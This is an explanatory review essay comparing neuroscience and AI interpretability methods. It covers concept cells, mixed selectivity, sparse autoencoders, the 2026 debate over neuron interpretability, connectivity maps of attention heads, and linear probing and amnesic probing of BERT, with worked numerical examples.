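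Quian Quiroga and colleagues had warned against the idea of one neuron per concept. Eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. They also argued that if each unit responded to only one concept, they would have been unlikely to find the right picture for so many units in so short a time. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each unit responds to exactly one of them. Fewer than 1 unit in 100 should then respond to a set of 94 pictures, but about 13 in 100 did. Part of this gap arose because the researchers favoured familiar subjects, reused pictures that had already produced responses and often recorded several neurons as one unit, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

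The opposite claim, that a concept depends on only one neuron, is even less plausible. If a patient had only one Halle Berry neuron among the many millions in the region, an electrode would almost certainly miss it, so a patient in whom one is found probably has many. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a review, describes a concept as the firing of a group of cells called an assembly. A picture may activate some of these cells and a spoken name may activate others, and in either case those cells then activate the rest.

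Researchers also disagree about what the selective units respond to. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* that some neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to groups of faces that look alike, whoever the faces belong to. If a test set contains only one person with the kind of face a neuron responds to, that neuron can be mistaken for one that recognizes the person. Testing with written names helps rule this out, but only eight of the 132 responsive units in the 2005 study responded selectively to both pictures of a person or thing and its written name.

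### Units that respond to combinations

Many units have tuning that can't be described in one phrase. In the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning and holding information in mind, a neuron's response often depends on several variables at once, such as which picture the animal saw and what it has to do next. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and in 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued that it is useful.

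Suppose a monkey sees a cat or a dog and has to do one of two tasks. Let a be 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog, and let b be 1 for the first task and 0 for the second. The monkey must press a button if exactly one of the two numbers is 1. A downstream neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold can't work this out from a and b alone, whatever the weights. It can't do so from a neuron that responds to the sum a + b either. But if another neuron responds only when both are 1, its activity is the product ab, and the downstream neuron can compute

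a + b − 2ab,

which is 1 in exactly the cases that call for a press. A neuron that responds to the sum has linear mixed selectivity, and one that responds to the product has nonlinear mixed selectivity. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that nonlinear mixing gives the population's activity more independent dimensions. The number of distinctions that a simple readout can draw grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

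Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result: the task variables could still be decoded from the population after the researchers excluded the neurons selective for them. The button example shows how this is possible. A neuron that fires whenever the monkey should press the button fires equally often for the cat and the dog, so by itself it carries no information about the animal. Combined with a neuron that signals the task, it identifies the animal every time. Testing each neuron separately for a preference between cats and dogs would miss this information.

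Rigotti and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This correlation fits the idea that the animals need the mixing but can't prove it. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* offers another explanation, that mixed codes can protect information against noise even when no downstream neuron needs the extra distinctions.

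Interpretability researchers have a different standard explanation, called superposition, for polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. A model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions in its activations. In this account, a neuron responds to two unrelated things because the model has too few neurons to give each feature its own, and the combination has no use of its own. A list of top-activating examples can't show which explanation is right for a given neuron.

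Nor does a clear tuning show that a unit is important. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in image-recognition networks with a measure adapted from neuroscience. For each unit, they compared the average activation for its preferred class of images, m, with its average for all other classes, r:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r).

A unit whose response averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and one that averages 5 for both has a selectivity of 0. The researchers then removed units and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. The measure covers only the classes the network was trained to name. A unit that detects fur responds to cats, dogs and bears, so it gets a low score even though its tuning is easy to describe.

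Selective units can still matter. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which researchers changed the behaviour of image networks by manipulating units with clear visual meanings.

### Sparse coding, from photographs to language models

If a unit's response is a mixture, a researcher can try to separate it into simpler parts. The usual mathematical method for this came from vision research. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why the visual cortex has cells like those that Hubel and Wiesel found. They had an algorithm rebuild small patches of nature photographs by adding up learned patterns, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. Most of the learned patterns were small stripes at particular angles, much like the receptive fields of the cat's cells. The algorithm used no data from those cells, so the result suggested that line detectors are an efficient way to describe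 natural scenes.

The method is called sparse coding. Let x be the list of numbers to explain, such as the brightness of each pixel or the activations in one layer of a language model. The learned features are directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ, and the amounts of them present in this particular x are s₁, s₂, …, sₘ. The algorithm tries to make the following cost as small as possible:

cost = ‖x − (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ)‖² + λ(|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₘ|).

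The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the sum of the amounts of all features in use. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts.

In this example, x = (3, 4), λ = 0.1, and the three features are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). There are more features than numbers in x, as in superposition.

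| Amounts used | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of d₁ and 4 of d₂ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 of d₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.95 of d₃ | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |
| Nothing | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The first two rows both rebuild x perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one that uses a single feature. The third row has the lowest total of error and penalty, because using slightly too little of d₃ reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Sparse coding with this penalty therefore tends to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

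A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this job faster than Olshausen and Field's algorithm, which had to search for the best amounts for each patch. The autoencoder's first layer computes the amounts in one step, and its second layer rebuilds x from them. Training adjusts both layers on a very large number of activations.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argues that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and gives as an example a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The researchers studied a small language model whose neurons had seemed hard to describe. They used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Sparse autoencoders soon became a standard tool for studying larger models.

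The autoencoder's training favours a short description, which may not be the one the model uses. In the example, the model might really have two separate features, d₁ and d₂, that often occur together in a ratio of three to four. Training would still favour d₃. An autoencoder can also find describable features in a network with random weights, and a second training run can produce a partly different set of features. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a feature to check whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

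Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL (Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning), a sparse autoencoder for recordings of neurons. It grew out of several years of research at Harvard. According to Ba, that research began before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models, so DUNL was not simply borrowed from AI research.

DUNL models a neuron's activity over time as a sum of short response shapes, called kernels. Each kernel may occur at only a few moments, and its strength can differ each time. One use is to study dopamine neurons, which respond both to how noticeable a stimulus is (its salience) and to how valuable it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the salience kernel is 4, 2 and 0 spikes in three successive time steps, and the value kernel is 0, 3 and 3. A small reward might produce each kernel at strength 1, which gives 4, 5 and 3 spikes. A larger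 but equally noticeable reward might double only the strength of the value kernel, which gives 4, 8 and 6. A researcher who counted only total spikes would see a rise from 12 to 18 but could not tell which response had grown. DUNL estimates the two strengths separately, and can do so for one neuron on one trial.

The team also used DUNL on responses to whisker stimulation and to pulses of odour. A person usually has to label the components afterwards, as with those found in language models. Ba asks whether components found this way are the true ones, and suggests studying brains and AI models on puzzles and games, whose clear rules limit the possible explanations.

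### The 2026 return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders were meant to solve a problem with neurons, but in 2026 several groups questioned how serious that problem was. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers can describe a model's computations as sparsely with its feed-forward neurons as with autoencoder features. If so, they can trace a computation through the model's own neurons without training a second network.

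*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately. Another 7 per cent or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata had earlier helped to make the original case that neurons are polysemantic, as a co-author of *Zoom In*. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

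Cammarata gives several reasons for the change, one of which is that some of the old evidence was misread. *Zoom In* had presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, to be stored there until later layers recovered it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Another reason is that InceptionV1's design was partly at fault. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent are in a network with newer design features and the same size and training data.

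The essay also argues that many apparently unrelated responses have a common history. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic.

The 90 per cent figure is rough. It comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these count as one thing or several is partly subjective. The comparison with 2023 also mixes different models, tools and criteria, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure how much cleaner models have become.

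Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they evaluated. Given a description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text.

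However, random text is an easy contrast, so the description "ships" would do well on this test even if the neuron fired only for the *Titanic*. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions must capture much of what drives the neurons. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

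Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, for John the Ripper in the first and John the Evangelist in the second, though its inputs alone make it seem polysemantic. An automated description based on those inputs doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

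Neuroscientists can rarely trace a neuron's output in this way. If they could, some mixed selectivity in the brain might look simpler.

The 1 per cent figure is consistent with a neuron contributing one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons even if each of them is readable.

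*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects mainly to the number of neurons involved. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active for each token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even a clear description of each of those 286,000 neurons would not yet explain why the model produced a particular word.

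The group also found that Goodfire's result depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used.

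testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects to the choice of prompts. People want interpretability partly in order to anticipate unexpected and harmful behaviour, which may appear only on unusual prompts. A neuron that matters only on such prompts would hardly affect an average loss, and its top-activating examples in ordinary text might be misleading.

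In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need to compress information. Linsefors does not expect it in the feed-forward neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need probes or autoencoders for the residual stream. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

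## Mapping connections and correlated activity

An accurate description of every unit in a network does not explain how the units work together. To study this, neuroscientists map structural connectivity, which is how parts are wired together, and functional connectivity, which is how parts tend to be active at the same time. In brain imaging, the parts are usually brain regions, not single neurons. In 2026, AI researchers made both kinds of map for language models, with attention heads in place of brain regions.

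### How scanners estimate the two maps

Diffusion MRI measures the movement of water in the brain, which travels more easily along a bundle of fibres than across it. Each point in a typical scan covers a few millimetres, while the fibres that join distant brain regions are a few micrometres thick, so the scanner can't follow a single fibre. Software estimates the direction of the fibres at each point and draws lines by following those directions through the brain. *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain*, a review, describes this method, tractography, as "inferential, not photographic".

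*The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography* (Maier-Hein, Neher et al., 2017) measured how accurately fibre bundles can be reconstructed from diffusion scans. The researchers simulated a scan of a brain with 25 known bundles and invited others to reconstruct them. Twenty groups submitted 96 attempts. The average attempt found at least part of 21 real bundles, but also produced 88 that did not exist. Sharper scans alone would not fix this, because the software still produced about 100 false bundles when given the exact fibre directions. Where two bundles meet, the directions alone don't show whether the bundles cross or only touch and then bend apart.

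Researchers usually estimate functional connectivity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. In a resting-state scan, the person lies still without a task. Researchers average the signal within each brain region and calculate the correlation between every pair of regions. A correlation of 1 means two signals rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

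There are other ways to measure functional connectivity, but no known right answer to check them against. In *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025) applied 239 measures to scans of 326 people. Structural connectivity explained between none and a quarter of the variation in functional connectivity, depending on the measure.

### Why connected parts and correlated parts differ

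Part of the mismatch between the structural and functional maps comes from errors in tractography, but the maps would differ even if both were perfect. Honey, Sporns and colleagues reported in 2009 that strong functional connections are common between regions with no direct structural connection. One reason is that signals can travel between them through other regions.

Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, showed how much indirect routes can matter. They trained small artificial networks whose units feed back into one another, and compared the connections with the ideal way of combining inputs into outputs. In a task that involved averaging groups of inputs, the direct weights between internal units correlated at only 0.24 with the ideal pattern, while the sum of multi-step routes from input to output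 correlated at 0.99.

Two parts can also be active together because a third part drives both. *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation* (Reid, Headley and colleagues, 2019) calls this common-input problem perhaps the biggest barrier to progress in research on functional connectivity. Suppose region C sends signals to regions A and B, and nothing else links A and B. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with C, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though stimulating A would not affect B.

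The usual correction is partial correlation, which removes the part of each signal that C can predict and correlates what is left:

partial correlation of A and B = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

Here r_AB is the ordinary correlation between A and B, and the other r terms are defined the same way. In the example, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64, so the partial correlation is 0. If A and B had a correlation of 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.06 / 0.36, or about 0.17, and a weak link would remain. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, measures that remove shared influence were among those that agreed best with structural connectivity.

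The correction can also create false links. Suppose A and B are independent and equally variable, and C is the sum of their signals. Then r_AB is 0, and r_AC and r_BC are both about 0.71. The formula gives −0.5 / 0.5, or −1, a perfect negative correlation between two unrelated regions. Reid and colleagues suggest discarding any link that appears only after the correction. That works in this case but not in all more complicated ones.

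Partial correlation can only remove a common input that has been recorded, and neuroscientists record few of a brain's neurons. Even recording all of them would not be enough. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) tested sophisticated methods on unlimited data from every cell in a circuit. The methods still tended to infer connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was highly correlated, because their assumptions about how the circuit behaves did not exactly match the circuit.

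### Attention heads as the regions of a language model

Researchers who have a language model's parameters can calculate its connections directly instead of inferring them from activity. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated structural connectivity from the weights and functional connectivity from the activations. They describe the comparison with brains as purely methodological. They treat attention heads as the counterpart of brain regions, and the residual stream, through which earlier heads affect later ones, as the counterpart of the fibres between regions. Their equivalent of a resting-state scan is to run the model on varied text with no particular task.

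Each head has four weight matrices (tables of numbers). The query matrix Q and the key matrix K determine which positions in the text the head takes information from. The value matrix V selects the information, and the output matrix O writes it into the residual stream. An earlier head A can affect what a later head B computes as its queries, keys or values, so there are three measures of structural connectivity:

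- query route: ‖V_A O_A Q_B K_Bᵀ‖
- key route: ‖V_A O_A K_B Q_Bᵀ‖
- value route: ‖V_A O_A V_B O_B‖

The ᵀ means rows and columns are swapped. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the resulting matrix. The result is large if A writes strongly along directions that B reads, and zero if B reads none of them. The total structural connectivity is the sum of the three.

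For functional connectivity, the researchers reduce each head's activity at each token to one number, the length of the vector oᵢ(t) that head i adds to the residual stream at token t:

xᵢ(t) = ‖oᵢ(t)‖.

They then correlate these numbers across all tokens for every pair of heads. Two heads that are active on the same tokens can have a high correlation even if they write unrelated information.

Common input is a serious problem here, because all heads in a layer read the same residual stream. Li and colleagues therefore also record the length of the residual stream at each token, remove the part of each head's activity that this length predicts, and correlate the remainders. Brain researchers similarly remove the average signal of the whole brain. But the length is a single number per token, while the heads of Llama-3.1-8B read 4,096, so two heads that respond to the same word can still look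 connected after the correction.

Two attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output before producing its own. Any dependable correlation between them must therefore come from something they share.

### The test on Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. The heads in each layer share key and value matrices in groups of four to save memory, but each head has its own query and output matrices. Li and colleagues used these groups as a known structure that their maps should recover.

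The researchers fixed three hypotheses before collecting any data from the model. Heads in the same group should have more similar incoming connections than heads in different groups, and their activity should be more strongly correlated. Heads in the same group should also tend to land in the same community when an algorithm sorts heads by correlated activity alone, looking for communities with more internal correlation than expected by chance. The researchers measured activity on about 50,000 tokens of text.

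| Measure | Same group | Comparison | Does it follow from the architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of incoming connections, key route | 0.997 | 0.958 between groups | Yes, by construction |
| Similarity of incoming connections, value route | 0.995 | 0.942 between groups | Yes, by construction |
| Similarity of incoming connections, query route | 0.981 | 0.958 between groups | Possibly in part |
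| Average strength of correlation, same layer | 0.360 | 0.176 between groups | Not guaranteed |
| Community purity | 79.5% | 68.5% by chance | Not guaranteed |

For each test, the researchers shuffled the heads' labels 10,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. No shuffle matched the real result, so chance is very unlikely to explain the results. But some of them are uninformative, because heads that share key and value matrices are bound to have nearly the same incoming connections by those two routes. Li and colleagues treat the query route as a real test, but its formula also contains the shared key matrix, so some of the similarity there may be built in too.

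The result for correlated activity is more informative, because heads with separate query and output matrices could have behaved quite differently from one another. But the heads in a group share keys and values, which are a kind of common input. The figure of 0.360 shows that the method can detect a known similarity from activity, but it does not show that the heads in a group communicate.

Purity is the share of a group's heads that fall in the group's most common community, averaged over all groups. Its chance level is high because the groups are so small. If each head were assigned to one of two communities by coin toss, a group of four would have an average purity of about 69 per cent. The algorithm therefore only partly recovered the groups.

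The two maps of Llama agreed very little. The correlation between structural and functional connectivity was 0.075 over the whole model, and fell from 0.173 in the first third of the layers to 0.011 in the last. In brains, structural and functional connectivity agree best in sensory and motor areas, according to *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*. Llama's early layers resemble sensory areas in being closest to the input, but Li and colleagues found the strongest agreement in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Small, an older model, so the parallel may not hold across language models.

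Li and colleagues also ran a harder test on GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had traced how this model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and had identified 26 heads with seven roles by intervening on the model. Li and colleagues checked whether communities based on correlated activity in ordinary text matched these roles, using a score from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). After the correction for common input, the score was 0.37. Shuffling the role labels gave about 0.17, which is a fairer comparison than the 0.05 scored by a network of the same shape with random weights.

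Some of the remaining match may be due to the heads' layers. Heads with the same role in this circuit mostly sit in the same or neighbouring layers, and heads in the same layer are correlated whatever their roles. The test shuffled the roles among all 26 heads, so it can't separate the effect of role from the effect of layer.

### Importing the null models too

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous position paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, warns about this kind of problem. It reports no experiments, but argues that interpretability researchers who borrow the vocabulary of brain network research should also borrow its null models and its knowledge of how such analyses fail. A null model for a transformer should preserve features such as layer order and the number of connections, so that researchers don't mistake the effects of the architecture for something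 the model has learned.

One borrowed term is "small-world", which describes a network with tight local clusters but short paths between distant parts. A common measure is

σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random),

where C is the amount of clustering, L is the average path length, and the other two values come from the null model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network of heads has C = 0.6 and L = 2.2. Against random networks with 0.2 and 2.0, σ is 2.7, which looks impressive. If random networks that keep the layers intact already have 0.55 and 2.1, σ is only 1.04.

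Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, used a related index and found that it tended to be higher in models that did better on reasoning problems. It also rose as one model improved during training, but many other things change during training too. Their random networks preserved each head's number of connections but not the layers, so common input within layers may account for some of the clustering. They found stronger evidence when they removed weights from six models but spared more of the heads that their map marked as important. The models lost less performance than with competing methods.

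*A Path Already Walked* asks researchers to state a "graph contract": which components count as nodes, how effects become connections, which prompts they used, which null model applies, and what behaviour the map should predict. It also proposes eight tests, each with a result that would count as failure. For example, communities of heads should match independently identified functions, and the claim fails if the match is no better than chance.

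Without such rules, a researcher has many chances to get an attractive map. For instance, Li and colleagues tried 16 settings for how finely the algorithm divides the heads and kept the one with the highest score. Coarser settings subtract a smaller correction for chance from the score, so choosing the highest score favours a few large communities. A different selection rule could have given a different purity.

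### What the maps leave to intervention

Structural connectivity shows that one part could affect another, and functional connectivity shows that the two are active together. Neither shows that activity in the first part changes the second. Neuroscientists call that influence effective connectivity, and the most direct way to measure it is to change the first part and observe the second.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons in a tiny worm whose wiring diagram biologists already had. In 113 worms, they activated neurons in the head one at a time with light and recorded the responses of the others by calcium imaging. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably produced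 a response in the other, by a strict standard.

The responses agreed poorly with a simulation based on the wiring. Many directly wired pairs of neurons showed no response, and some pairs responded strongly although the simulation predicted almost no response. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without passing through a synapse, and the wiring diagram doesn't include these signals. In mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, the responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly. The map of responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

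Unlike a brain, a transformer has no diffusing chemical signals, and its weights are known exactly. But a complete wiring diagram did not make a microprocessor easy to explain. Li and colleagues' map also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which can pass information from one head to another or drive several heads at once. Li and colleagues propose using their maps to choose which heads to investigate with interventions. Llama-3.1-8B has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, so even a rough guide to which pairs to test first could save a lot of work.

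## Decoding information from internal activity

Researchers try to decode activity to find out what information a brain region or a layer of a model carries, which maps of correlated activity don't show. They pick a known fact about the input, such as whether a picture shows an animal, and check whether they can work it out from the activity alone.

### The same classifier in both fields

In brain imaging, this method is called multi-voxel pattern analysis. A voxel is a small cube of a scan, often 2 or 3 millimetres wide. Interpretability researchers call their version a linear probe. The procedure is the same in both fields:

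1. The researchers present many inputs with known labels and record a list of n numbers, x, for each. In a brain scan, these are the responses of n voxels. In a language model, they are usually the n numbers of the residual stream at one token.
2. On part of the data, they fit a weight for each number and a constant b, so that the score below is positive for one label and negative for the other.
3. They use the fitted weights to predict the labels of the remaining data, and compare the accuracy with guessing.

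score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Support vector machines and logistic regression fit the weights differently, but the fitted classifier has the same formula. A support vector machine, common in brain imaging, puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each label. Logistic regression, common in probing, converts the score into a probability.

The third step, testing on new data, is needed because a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can fit almost any labelling of a hundred examples perfectly, even a random one. A perfect fit to those examples therefore doesn't show that the classifier has found a real pattern.

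Even good accuracy on new data can mislead if the labels correlate with something else. In experiments on attention, one symbol often cues people to attend to the left and another to the right, so a classifier may succeed by distinguishing the symbols. *Decoding Visual Spatial Attention Control* therefore included trials in which a single symbol cued people to choose a side themselves. Classifiers could still decode the chosen side in every visual region tested.

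Failing to decode information from a brain scan is weaker evidence that the information is absent than failing to decode it from a model. Each voxel in a scan combines signals from many neurons, and the signals of neurons with opposite preferences can cancel out, while a probe on a model gets the exact activations.

### Information that the output ignores

Suppose a tiny network judges whether a film review is positive, and its internal activity consists of two numbers. The first is 2 for a positive review and −2 for a negative one. The second is 1 for a review in the past tense and −1 for one in the present. The network answers "positive" whenever the first number is above zero.

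A probe for tense with weights w = (0, 1) and b = 0 is right every time. To erase what the probe found, a researcher removes the part of x that lies along w:

x_erased = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w.

| Review | Activity | Probe's score for tense | Activity after erasure | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, past | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | Positive |
| Positive, present | (2, −1) | −1 | (2, 0) | Positive |
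| Negative, past | (−2, 1) | 1 | (−2, 0) | Negative |
| Negative, present | (−2, −1) | −1 | (−2, 0) | Negative |

After the erasure, nobody can decode tense from the activity, but every answer is the same as before, so the network did not use the tense information that the activity had contained.

### Linking brain scans to reaction times

In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) looked for unused information in the human visual system. They analysed scans of 15 people who had seen 92 pictures, each for half a second, while doing an unrelated task. For each voxel, they trained a classifier on a small cluster of neighbouring voxels to separate pictures of people and animals from all the others.

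They then tested whether the same classifier could predict behaviour. Fifty other people, recruited online, sorted the pictures into the two categories as fast as they could. If the brain draws a boundary like the classifier's, pictures far from the boundary should be easy to sort, and people should respond to them faster. The distance from the boundary is

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

The researchers repeated the analysis with finer distinctions, and with scans of 15 people who had seen a different set of 118 pictures.

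| Distinction | Voxels where decoding worked | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| People and animals, or other things | 11,745 | 6,410 for people and animals, 0 for other things |
| The same, with the second set of pictures | 8,824 | 2,015 for people and animals, 0 for other things |
| Faces or bodies | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Humans or animals | 4,863 | 0 for either |

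The link to behaviour was most common in the later regions of the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas important for recognizing objects. In the early visual areas, the category could often be decoded from activity that did not predict how fast people sorted the pictures.

Some of this gap may be statistical. The second set contained only 27 people and animals, which is few for a correlation, and the reaction times came from people who were never scanned. Grootswagers and colleagues warn that a missing correlation doesn't prove that the brain ignores the information, since the brain might use it for another task or combine it over a larger area. A correlation doesn't prove that the brain uses the information, either. They suggest disturbing the regions directly, for example with magnetic pulses.

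*Decoding the Brain*, a paper on the limits of these methods, describes a 2007 test in which people tried to tell shapes apart in a scanner. The researchers reasoned that if the brain uses the decodable information, decoding should work better on trials that people get right. The test gave one of the first signs that behaviour depends on only some of what a scanner can pick up.

### Grammar that a network does not need

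With an artificial network, researchers can go further and choose training data that makes a piece of information useless for the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with sentence-reading networks of a type that predates transformers. The networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained one network only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Because tense never varied, tracking it could not help the network. They trained a comparison network on the same number of ordinary pairs.

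The researchers then probed both networks for tense, using sentences in the past and the present. In one design, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate on the network that did not need tense and 82.9 per cent on the one that did. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Across four designs and three grammatical properties, probe accuracy on the two networks never differed by more than 3 percentage points.

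Much of the grammatical information that the networks did not need came from their initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers started the same design from random vectors, accuracy in decoding tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. This is still above chance, so the networks had also learned some information about tense that was of no particular use for their task.

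### Erasing information from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether BERT, a 2018 language model that learned to fill in missing words, uses particular information by erasing it. They trained a linear classifier for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained a new classifier on what remained, repeating this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT's final step still produced the right word. Before any erasure, it was right about 94 per cent of the time, because in this test BERT could see the word in question.

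| Property | Decoding accuracy | Always choosing the most common label | Words right after erasure | Words right after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
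| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could decode where phrases start and end quite well, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties, decoding accuracy had almost no relation to the damage from erasure, although six is a small number for such a comparison. When BERT predicted hidden words instead, erasing the phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last.

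The large drops in the table are harder to interpret, because erasure can remove too much. Suppose that most past-tense examples in the film reviews happened to be positive, and the fitted probe was tilted as a result, with w = (0.6, 0.8). Erasing that direction turns the activity (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). The number that determines the answer shrinks from 2 to 0.8, although the network never used tense. For grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-number vectors. The random removal shows that erasing that many directions, even ones chosen at random, would have ruined most of BERT's predictions.

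Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with more careful erasure. Mean projection removes one direction per label, from the average activity for all other labels to the average for that label. LEACE is more elaborate and provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. Both methods needed to remove only 41 directions to erase grammatical relations. After LEACE, BERT still got 86.8 per cent of the words right, compared with 93.7 per cent after the removal of 41 random directions. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers its accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 87 under the older method.

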